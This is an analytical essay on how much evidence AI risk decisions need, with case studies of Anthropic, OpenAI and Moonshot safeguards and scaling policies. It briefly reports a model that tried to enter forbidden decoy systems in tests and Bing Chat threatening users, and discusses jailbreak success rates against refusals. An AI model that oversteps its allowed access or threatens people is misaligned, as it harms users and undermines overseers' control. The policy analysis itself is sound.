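For the company with the hacking model, an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of nine may be good enough for one decision and useless for another. People buy smoke alarms with no evidence that their own house will burn, because an alarm is cheap and a fire can kill them. A criminal court wants far more evidence before it sends someone to prison. Decisions about AI vary just as much in how much evidence they need. That depends on the downsides of acting and of not acting, whether anyone can reverse the decision, and whether waiting will bring better evidence.

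### The break-even probability

Imagine a safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the damage from a certain kind of cyberattack, which would otherwise cost $2 billion. If the attack were certain to happen this year, the safeguard would prevent $1 billion of damage. If the attack had a 10% chance of happening, the safeguard would prevent $100 million on average. It pays for itself when:

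yearly probability of the attack × $1 billion > $50 million

The break-even probability is therefore 5%. An estimate of 6% to 40% is enough to justify the safeguard. An estimate of 4% to 6% leaves it unclear whether the safeguard is worthwhile, but this matters little because the wrong choice costs at most $10 million a year.

The 5% break-even probability depends on the safeguard as much as on the attack. If the safeguard cuts the damage by only a quarter, the break-even probability rises to 10%. If it halves the damage but also blocks legitimate security work that would have prevented $40 million of other losses, its total cost is $90 million and the break-even probability is 9%. Some people would pay extra to avoid a disaster, as they do when they buy insurance. If they treat the $2 billion loss as twice as bad as its dollar value, the break-even probability falls from 5% to 2.5%.

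The decision also depends on who bears the damage. If the company would bear only a tenth of it, and its customers and the public the rest, the safeguard saves the company money only when the yearly probability of an attack exceeds 50%. The company could then reject a safeguard that is well worth its cost for society as a whole, and more evidence about the attack would not fix that problem.

### What better evidence is worth

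Suppose the yearly probability of the attack is either 12% or 1%, depending on whether the model really helps criminals, and that the average is 3%. For that average to be right, the chance that the true figure is 12% must be 2 in 11, or about 18%. On present evidence the safeguard does not pay, because it would prevent $30 million of damage a year for $50 million. But a study might change the decision:

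1. There is a 2 in 11 chance that the company learns the probability is 12%. It then buys the safeguard, which prevents $120 million of damage for $50 million, a gain of $70 million a year.
2. There is a 9 in 11 chance that it learns the probability is 1%. It then goes without the safeguard, as it would have done anyway, and gains nothing.
3. The expected gain is 2/11 × $70 million, or about $12.7 million a year.

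Decision analysts call this gain the value of information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* defines it, for someone who cares only about average gains and losses, as the expected monetary benefit of learning a fact before choosing. The Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than a sixth of $12.7 million, so even an expensive study can appear to be worth much more than it costs.

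However, no real study would establish for certain which probability is right. A trial measures one factor in the risk, such as how often volunteers succeed, and even that measurement can be wrong. In an MIT lecture, de Neufville uses the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what a test is worth, so an analyst can rule out any test that costs more. The table shows how far below that limit the value of an imperfect study can fall. An "alarm" is a result that points to the higher risk.

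| Study | Chance of an alarm if the risk is 12% | Chance of an alarm if the risk is 1% | Estimated risk after an alarm | Estimated risk after no alarm | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 12% | 1% | $12.7 million |
| Large trial | 80% | 5% | 9.6% | 1.5% | $8.5 million |
| Small trial | 36% | 5% | 7.8% | 2.4% | $2.9 million |
| Unreliable test | 60% | 40% | 3.8% | 2.4% | Nothing |

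The small trial has the same power that Hong and colleagues calculated for the Active Site trial if AI doubled the odds of success. It is worth only about a third as much as the large one, so the company should be willing to pay up to $5.6 million a year more for the large trial.

The unreliable test provides some evidence but has no value for this decision. Even after an alarm, the estimated risk stays below 5%, so the company would do the same thing whatever the result. A result could change the decision only if it were at least 2.6 times as likely under the higher risk as under the lower one. A company could run and publish many tests like this without learning anything that affects its choice, unless it combined their results.

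Information is usually worth most when the decision is close. Bickel cites proofs of this for a simple kind of choice between two options in *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information*, but warns that no general rule holds. In the example, perfect information would be worth about $25 million a year if the average risk were exactly 5%, but only about $3 million if it were 1.5%.

Disagreement about the size of the harm can matter more than disagreement about the probability of an attack. Estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime differ by a factor of ten, and estimates for a single type of attack may be no better. The next table uses the same two probabilities and changes only the damage from the attack.

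| Damage from the attack | Break-even probability | Best choice on present evidence | Value of learning the true probability, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 20% | No safeguard | Nothing |
| $1 billion | 10% | No safeguard | $1.8 million |
| $2 billion | 5% | No safeguard | $12.7 million |
| $4 billion | 2.5% | Safeguard | $24.5 million |
| $10 billion | 1% | Safeguard | Nothing |

If the attack would do $500 million of damage, the safeguard isn't worth buying even at 12%. If it would do $10 billion, the safeguard at least breaks even at 1%. In both cases, a trial of how much AI helps attackers would be a waste of money, however well the researchers ran it. People who disagree about whether the damage would be $500 million or $10 billion should study the damage first.

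### Delay and decisions that nobody can reverse

A study is worth less if its results arrive late or soon go out of date. If a new model makes the small trial's results useless after six months, the trial is worth about $1.5 million, which is less than the cost of the Active Site trial.

A company can act while it waits for a study. Suppose the average risk were 6% instead of 3%. On present evidence, the safeguard would then be expected to save $10 million a year more than it costs, so the company should install it at once and remove it if a study later finds that the risk is 1%. The need for more research justifies postponing the safeguard only if installing it is hard to undo, or if the safeguard wouldn't pay for itself on present evidence.

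Reversibility can turn the decision around entirely. Suppose that releasing a model would bring its users $70 million of benefits a year, but would also add a 12% or 1% yearly chance of the $2 billion attack, again averaging 3%. The expected damage is $60 million a year, so release looks worthwhile by $10 million. A study will reveal the true probability in a year. These are the expected net benefits over five years:

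| | Release now | Wait a year for the study |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, which the company can withdraw | $174 million | $164 million |
| Open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw | $50 million | $164 million |

The evidence is the same for both models, but the company should release the closed model now, because it can withdraw that model if the study finds a high risk. It should hold back the open-weight model, because if the risk turns out to be 12%, the damage will continue for all five years. This calculation assumes that no rival publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.

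Restrictions can be hard to reverse too. A company can change a filter in days, but a law may take years to repeal, and by then companies and officials may have built their routines around it. A government unsure about a restrictive law therefore has some of the same reasons to wait as a company unsure about an open-weight release. Including an expiry date in the law reduces the problem.

### Proving danger and proving safety

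An analyst can ask whether the evidence shows that the risk is high enough to act, or whether it shows that the risk is low enough not to. These are different questions, because evidence often shows neither. If the break-even probability is 5%, the company should buy the safeguard when the plausible range is 6% to 20%, and needn't when the range is 0.5% to 3%. A range of 1% to 12% doesn't support either conclusion, because it includes probabilities above and below 5%.

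When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines whether the company buys the safeguard. The company must buy it if it has to prove safety, but goes without it if critics have to prove danger. The small trial in the earlier table could leave the evidence inconclusive, because finding no significant effect would lower the estimated risk only from 3% to 2.4%. A company would be wrong to cite that result as proof of safety, and a critic would be wrong to cite the trial's wide range of possible effects as proof of danger.

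Several proposals would put the burden of proving safety on developers. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that in mature high-risk industries, the developer or manufacturer has to show that its activities keep risk below an acceptable level. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers write a structured argument that a model is safe enough and not deploy it until the argument has passed internal review. Early arguments can rest on the model's inability to do dangerous tasks. Once a model can do them, the developer needs a different argument, such as that its safeguards work. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also calls for developers to prove safety beforehand instead of leaving others to find failures afterwards.

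The best reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that it has the model, the usage records and the money for tests. Critics outside the company often can't produce the evidence even when it exists. But safety can be extremely hard to prove. To show from a lack of incidents alone, with 95% confidence, that the yearly probability of an attack is below 5%, a company would need 59 years without one. Proving danger from incidents is no easier. If the true probability were 12%, the first $2 billion attack would come after about eight years on average, and there would be a 32% chance of nine years in a row without one. Both sides therefore have to rely on tests, trials and risk models, and a sensible rule has to specify which of these count and how good they must be.

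### The case for acting on early warnings

In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that don't work or do harm, and may entrench them, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report does not state which mistake is worse.

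Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry more about waiting. They argue that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. Their example is the Challenger space shuttle, which by their account had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. Engineers had warned of the danger, but the earlier successes made the warnings easier to neglect.

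Companies also control much of the evidence. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. Casper and colleagues also quote a legal guide that warns businesses about employees who put safety concerns in emails, because an opposing lawyer may use the emails in court. This seems to be their best argument, because if a government will act only on evidence that a company holds, the company does better by not looking for a risk or not writing it down.

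They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which spent decades exaggerating scientific doubt. The history shows that an industry can use a demand for proof to delay regulation, but someone who asks for evidence may also just want to know the answer. The comparison is a poor guide to how dangerous AI is. By the mid-1960s, researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, while there is no comparably strong evidence on how much AI adds to cybercrime.

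Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how developers work. They don't want governments to restrict AI on weak evidence, and they accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban. But they think limited understanding is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced models, requiring outside risk assessments, reporting incidents, and protecting whistleblowers.

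The value of information supports this. A reporting rule that costs $1 million a year can be worthwhile even if the risk is probably low, as long as the reports have a reasonable chance of changing an expensive decision. But some of the 15 proposals, such as outside assessments, could cost much more than paperwork, and a small developer would find them harder to afford. Each rule should also have a plausible way to change someone's mind. A register that nobody reads would not change any decisions, much like the unreliable test in the table.

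### The case for demanding proof of marginal risk

Those who want a higher bar usually ask for evidence of marginal risk. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argued in 2024 that governments should keep their existing approach to regulation until they understand AI's marginal risks. In a 2024 statement on Stanford RegLab's website, 17 researchers say that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence. They warn that major legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers don't understand the risks it addresses. Casper and colleagues object that five of the researchers had business ties that the statement didn't disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong.

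Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the six-step framework for marginal risk, and Arvind Narayanan make a more detailed case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They say that a government measure needs more justification the more it has these three features:

- It responds to harm that people expect, not harm that has happened.
- It restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals might misuse.
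- It bypasses the normal process of making law, for example through an emergency order.

Kapoor and Narayanan point to the harm past restrictions have done. The US government once limited exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also note that free automatic tools have for years been better than people at finding certain software flaws. These tools became standard for defenders.

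Their main practical objection is that restrictions don't work for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Withholding a model would therefore delay access to similar capabilities by a few months at most. For a longer delay, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, license releases, and probably keep tightening the rules.

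The value of a few months' delay depends on what defenders do with the time. If the company gives its hacking model to software makers first and they repair the worst flaws, three months could prevent a lot of damage, but if nobody repairs anything, the delay mostly postpones the harm. A short delay can still be good value if the company can stop paying for it when rivals catch up. For a $50 million safeguard that helps for only six months, the break-even yearly probability doubles from 5% to 10% if the company pays the full cost up front, but stays at 5% if it can stop paying after six months.

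The comparison with older flaw-finding tools is less convincing. Those tools helped people who already knew a lot about software, while RAND's test with Claude Code suggests that an agent can do most of the work for someone who doesn't. Defenders may still benefit more than attackers, but the history of the older tools can't establish that.

Kapoor and Narayanan would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. For example, they want AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids. Justifying these measures takes less evidence about AI because they also work against attacks that don't use it. A hospital can decide whether to repair its systems based on the total risk of an attack, without knowing how much of that risk comes from AI. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American governments have been slow to invest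 in resilience, so a company can't safely count on defences that haven't been funded yet.

### What is wrong with "better safe than sorry"

Many people who want to act early appeal to the precautionary principle, which says roughly that a lack of certainty about a danger is no excuse for ignoring it. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) shows that versions of the principle differ greatly. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In the main example, the $50 million safeguard isn't cost-effective at an average risk of 3%, so the Rio version would not require it, but the Wingspread version could require it until the company proved that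 the risk was low.

Sunstein rejects the strong version because every option carries risks, including regulation and doing nothing. A rule that forbids any step that might cause serious harm would therefore forbid them all. Releasing the hacking model, for example, might help criminals break into hospitals, but withholding it might leave hospitals with flaws that the model would have found. He argues that people think the principle gives an answer because they look at only some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed benefits, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and neglect how unlikely a bad outcome is.

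This is a strong objection to the principle as a general rule, but it doesn't show that early action is a mistake. Sunstein himself says that even a low risk may justify regulation. In a later article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he defends two narrower principles. When harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When the worst outcome would be a catastrophe, they should take special precautions against it. In the open-weight model example, keeping the option open by waiting for the study was worth $114 million more than publishing at once.

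Both principles still require some judgement about which catastrophes are plausible. Otherwise, anyone could block a release by imagining a bad enough outcome. A threat model that specifies the attacker, the steps and the harm is a reasonable minimum.

### Getting evidence before the decision

The two sides agree more than they appear to. The 2024 statement and Casper and colleagues both call for more research and transparency. Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also treats reducing uncertainty as a major goal of policy. The difficulty is producing evidence quickly enough to be useful.

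Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, writes in the article for METR that companies usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The trial took a four-person team more than a year, and companies launched four leading models while it was running. No company could run a trial like this before every release.

Righetti proposes running large trials on a schedule separate from model releases, perhaps twice a year, with several models in each. Companies would still run benchmarks before each release, and the trials would show whether the benchmark scores meant anything in practice. He thinks good staff are scarcer than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another. Benchmarks are cheaper to reuse, but models often reach the top scores within months, so developers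 must keep paying for new ones.

Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding a model is cheap while the participants are there. Adding one later is expensive because, as one researcher told Paskov and colleagues, it means recruiting a new group of people. Another interviewee suggested using staged releases as experiments. A company that can't give everyone access at once could coordinate with researchers on who gets it first, then compare early users with those still waiting. Because criminals don't report their results, this would work much better for studying legitimate security work than for studying crime.

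Two trials a year would cost about $3.8 million at Active Site's price. In the main example, one small trial is worth $2.9 million to the company, so two would cost more than they are worth unless the second added a lot. But many companies and governments could use the same results, and each would rather let somebody else pay. Righetti suggests pooled industry funding or trials run by government institutes, either of which would solve this problem.

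He also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them. Filters can take months to develop, and using them early gives companies time to stop them from blocking harmless questions. Suppose the $50 million safeguard takes six months to build, and building it early wastes $5 million if the trial then shows a low risk. The expected waste is 9/11 × $5 million, or about $4.1 million. If the trial shows a high risk, having the safeguard ready saves half a year's net benefit, or $35 million, so the expected gain is 2/11 × $35 million, or about $6.4 million. Building early is therefore worthwhile, even though the safeguard will probably be unnecessary.

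Righetti limits his proposal to releases that companies can at least partly undo. If a trial shows that a closed model needs stronger safeguards, its developer can add them, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, or if a single incident between trials would be intolerable, or if the next trial is too far away. In those cases the evidence has to come before the release, even if that causes a delay.

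### Evidence for each kind of decision

The requirements below are based on these costs and on how easily each decision can be reversed. They are starting points, because an unusually expensive filter or an unusually weak open-weight model could justify a different standard.

| Decision | If it is a mistake | How easy it is to reverse | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor accounts more closely | Staff waste time, and users lose some privacy | Easy, within days | A plausible threat model and a test showing that the model can help with one of its steps |
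| Add filters | Users can't do some legitimate work | Fairly easy, within days or weeks | Signs that the model helps with a step that holds attackers back, and a measurement of how many harmless requests the filter blocks |
| Restrict access to vetted users | Defenders and researchers outside the group lose a useful tool | Possible within weeks, but the lost time is gone | An estimate that the harm prevented exceeds the benefits lost, compared with what attackers already have |
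| Withhold the model | Everyone outside the company loses the benefits, and rivals may release something similar | Possible, but the lost time is gone | An estimate that harm would probably exceed benefits even with restricted access, and a reason to think that the delay will help |
| Publish the weights | Attackers can keep and modify a dangerous model | Impossible | Evidence of safety: even the high end of the estimated harm is acceptable after testers have tried to remove the safeguards and allowed for better tools in future |
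| Pass a law that requires testing or reports | Companies do unnecessary paperwork | Moderate | A plausible serious risk, and a reason to expect that the information will affect decisions |
| Pass a law that restricts development or release | A whole industry and its users lose benefits, perhaps for years | Hard | Several independent kinds of evidence that the marginal risk is large and that the restriction would reduce it, or a credible risk of irreversible catastrophe that milder measures can't prevent |

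## How AI companies have acted on uncertain estimates

Companies have usually had to decide with less evidence than that table requires. In the cases below, they had test scores and sometimes a small trial, but no measurement of how much crime or other harm would follow. For each decision, a reader can still ask what evidence the company had, what standard it applied, what it did, what the downsides were, and what anyone learned afterwards.

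### Anthropic's precaution over biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had never used before. They were meant to stop the model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop thieves from copying its parameters. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. But its policy required them for any model that it could not show to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so uncertainty was enough to trigger them.

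The main safeguard was a set of classifiers that scanned requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related material. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. To protect the model's parameters, it added more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. A large model's parameters take up so much space that this limit gives the company time to notice a theft. Copying a 2-terabyte file at 10 megabytes a second, for example, would take more than two days.

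Anthropic described the extra computing the classifiers needed as "moderate" and warned that they would sometimes block harmless questions. The measures targeted jailbreaks that work repeatedly across a whole subject and did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also exempts some users from the classifiers to avoid blocking legitimate research.

The Active Site laboratory trial, which began that summer, found no clear benefit for novices, but its results were so imprecise that Anthropic could not have used them to show that the model was safely below the threshold, even if it had had them in May. A company that promises to act unless it can rule out a danger will nearly always act, because ruling out a danger takes very large trials. That seems an acceptable drawback for filters, which a company can adjust within days. Anthropic kept the option of removing the filters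 if it later found that Opus 4 fell short of the threshold, but it now plans to keep protections at least as strong.

Just before Anthropic had to meet its ASL-3 security standard, it widened the standard's exceptions. Its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) dates the revision to 14 May 2025. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from many people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is sensible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

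*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to another change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, but its May 2025 policy contained no such definition. A spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy.

### OpenAI's two precautions

OpenAI applied a similar standard to biology in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use software, as "High" in biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. OpenAI says it had set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security in June, as its models approached the "High" threshold.

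A year later it took the same approach to hacking, with much more at stake:

- **7 August 2026:** OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on its Astra model. SecurityBrief Asia quotes its reason: "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only High.
- **18 August:** In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company described stronger monitoring and more secure research environments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing for the monitoring at about 20%.
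- **1 September:** After more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.
- **3 September:** OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly, with its most advanced hacking features limited to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's own tests confirmed its suspicion within four weeks. If it had waited for proof before tightening security, it would have spent those weeks working on a Critical model under rules meant for a weaker one. This is good evidence that acting on a preliminary result can be worthwhile, though the later tests confirmed only what the model could do and aren't evidence about harm.

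Preventing misuse was only one reason OpenAI delayed Astra. The company was also responding to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but some of the new controls guard against a model that breaks into systems without being told to. National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen these controls. In tests without the safeguards used in customers' versions, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into forbidden decoy systems 56% of the time, while Astra stayed within its task.

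The refusal rate bears most directly on criminals. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But a criminal can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, and ten prohibited requests in a row should attract attention, so the value of the refusals depends on how quickly OpenAI notices and bans the account. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may also mistake legitimate work for misuse.

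The broad release came just two days after the Critical designation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the tests in detail, is dated the day of the release, so outsiders could examine the evidence only after OpenAI had acted on it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its critics

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a limited group early access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. The model's record test scores didn't show how much more a criminal could do with it than with models already on sale. The restriction let some defenders use the model before attackers could, but defenders outside the group had to wait.

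The critics' best argument was that keeping Mythos Preview from criminals would protect hardly anyone if OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good at hacking. Epoch AI's comparison was evidence against their view, but RAND's follow-up test partly supported it. The test showed that two older Claude models could already hack simple targets without active defenders, so the restriction mattered mainly for harder targets.

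The restriction may also have delayed public access to a model with comparable hacking ability by only about half a year. Barry's October estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking puts GLM-5.3 at about the level of the best closed models in March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared.

None of this can settle whether the danger was overstated. British incident figures didn't surge before September, and forum members were still complaining in July that they got little out of AI. Both facts are consistent with the critics' view, but also with the restriction having worked by giving defenders time to repair flaws. To help tell which explanation is right, an analyst could count the serious flaws that early users fixed during the restricted period and check how many of them later models could find and exploit. If later models could exploit hardly any of those flaws, the delay achieved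 little.

Anthropic held back models again in the autumn because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Press accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed for six weeks. CyberScoop describes a delay to a release, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes a delay to training. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which reposts a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Anthropic seems to have paused releases because of the classifiers and separately delayed training.

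The classifiers' failure to meet the required standard is a better reason for a delay than a high capability score alone, because it concerns the risk that remains with the safeguards on. It is also harder for outsiders to assess, because they can test a released model's hacking ability but don't know what standard the classifiers had to meet or how far short they fell.

### Moonshot's filtered training data

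The Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it couldn't rely on account bans or filters on its own servers. Instead, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

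How large the cut seems depends on the comparison. The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack had six steps and the model's success rate were its chance of completing each one, its chance of completing all six would fall from 55% to 28%. But without the filtering, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than its predecessor. The filtering removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth, so the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one.

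Filtering has one advantage over training a model to refuse. A jailbreak can get a model to use knowledge it has, but can't supply knowledge it lacks. But someone who downloads the parameters can train the missing material back in. Moonshot therefore most needed to know the score after a skilled team had spent a few weeks trying to restore the lost ability. If that score is close to 90.5%, filtering slightly delays capable attackers and mostly inconveniences defenders, who lose the same skills. If it stays near 81%, other open-weight developers have good reason to copy the method.

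This evidence falls well short of the standard that the previous section's table sets for publishing a model's parameters. A score of 81% doesn't establish that the high end of the possible harm is acceptable. Moonshot deserves some credit for accepting a lower score on a test that customers might use to compare models.

### What the companies' thresholds demand

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February and updated it to version 3.4 in July. That version was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026). OpenAI's thresholds below come from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI began to rewrite in August 2026. Google DeepMind's threshold comes from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

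| Company and danger | What a model must do to cross the threshold | What the wording asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use them | Uplift, with no figure |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | Let a well-resourced team do without a scarce, world-leading specialist | Uplift, compared with the best AI models of 2023 |
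| Anthropic, hacking | No threshold | Nothing |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry (High) | Give novices meaningful help in making known threats | Uplift, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, hacking (High) | Remove bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale | Capability, with some attention to what holds attackers back |
| OpenAI, hacking (Critical) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step | Capability |
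| Google DeepMind, hacking | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Uplift and the resulting harm |

Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to what a decision-maker wants to know, but that makes it the hardest to test, because the company would need a risk model to apply it properly. OpenAI's Critical threshold is the easiest to test, because a tester can have the model attack well-protected systems and observe the result. That result wouldn't show how much crime the model would add, which also depends on whether rivals sell equally good models and on how much the model could be used for crimes that don't require crossing the threshold, such as running millions of convincing scams.

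To judge whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, companies have to infer uplift mostly from benchmarks and small trials. The fixed 2021 and 2023 baselines are a strength because they don't rise with each new release.

Anthropic's policy does not commit the company to particular safeguards at any level of hacking ability. This gap in its table is surprising, because concerns about hacking led to the company's most prominent restricted release, Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted that model by choice, and its thresholds would not require it to do the same next time.

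### If a rival releases a similar model

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have rules that take competitors' actions into account. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

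Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Since February it has divided its policy into plans that it will carry out alone and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be no safer. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but the delay will last only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

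Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another developer has released one first. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. This reply is accurate but incomplete. A promise that a company may revise still has value because breaking it in public is embarrassing, and the new version removes some of that embarrassment in advance.

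The change in Anthropic's RSP v3.0 affects misuse less than the debate about it suggests. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company will keep at least its ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. The clauses that depend on a lead over competitors apply to models that can automate AI research.

Anthropic has also made it somewhat harder to justify a release by arguing that rivals' models are just as dangerous. If that argument is a major part of a decision, the company must analyse its competitors' models and safeguards, explain the benefits of release, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must then both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds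 little to the risk from models others have released. This would let readers see when the total risk is rising, even if each release adds only a little.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can compare successive versions of Anthropic's policy, because the company publishes them with the changes marked. Researchers can rerun public benchmarks on a released model, but they can't easily repeat the most important tests, which often use private questions and a version of the model without safeguards.

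McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what a company should report about such tests. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in companies, governments, universities and civil society. It covers benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers and asks for six kinds of information:

1. **The threat.** Which danger does the test bear on, and what result would show that the model does or doesn't have the ability in question?
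2. **The test.** How many questions are there, who or what marks the answers, and how often do the markers agree?
3. **The effort.** Which version of the model did the testers use, which safeguards were on, and how hard did they try to get the best out of it?
4. **The result.** What were the average and the best scores, how uncertain are they, and how many times did the testers run the test?
5. **The comparison.** How well do people do on the same task, and who were those people?
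6. **The interpretation.** What did the company conclude, what would have changed its mind, how long did staff have to study the results before release, and did anyone disagree?

Without these details, readers may not notice that a familiar test has changed. OpenAI once turned a published multiple-choice biology test into open-ended questions to make it more realistic. The change probably improved the test, but the new scores are not comparable with the old ones.

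Anthropic's reporting on its own trials is uneven by these standards. The company set a threshold for a notable result in its trial of Mythos Preview with trained biologists, but gave no figure for the chemistry uplift from Claude Mythos 5. STREAM's main checklist is for benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues add preliminary guidance for human trials. They also think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to hacking.

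STREAM measures the quality of reporting, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. Full disclosure can also help attackers, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company give sensitive details to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. This only helps if the body has time to examine the details. Under STREAM, OpenAI would have to state how long its staff spent interpreting the Astra results before release, which would be more informative than the two-day gap between its announcements.

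Some weaknesses in tests become known only because a company admits them. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It judged the effect on safety to be minimal. Readers could not have spotted these omissions from the scores alone.

### When the developer marks its own work

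The company that estimates the risk of releasing a model also earns money from the release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the Responsible Scaling Policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision only after it is made, unless it relies heavily on comparisons with rivals.

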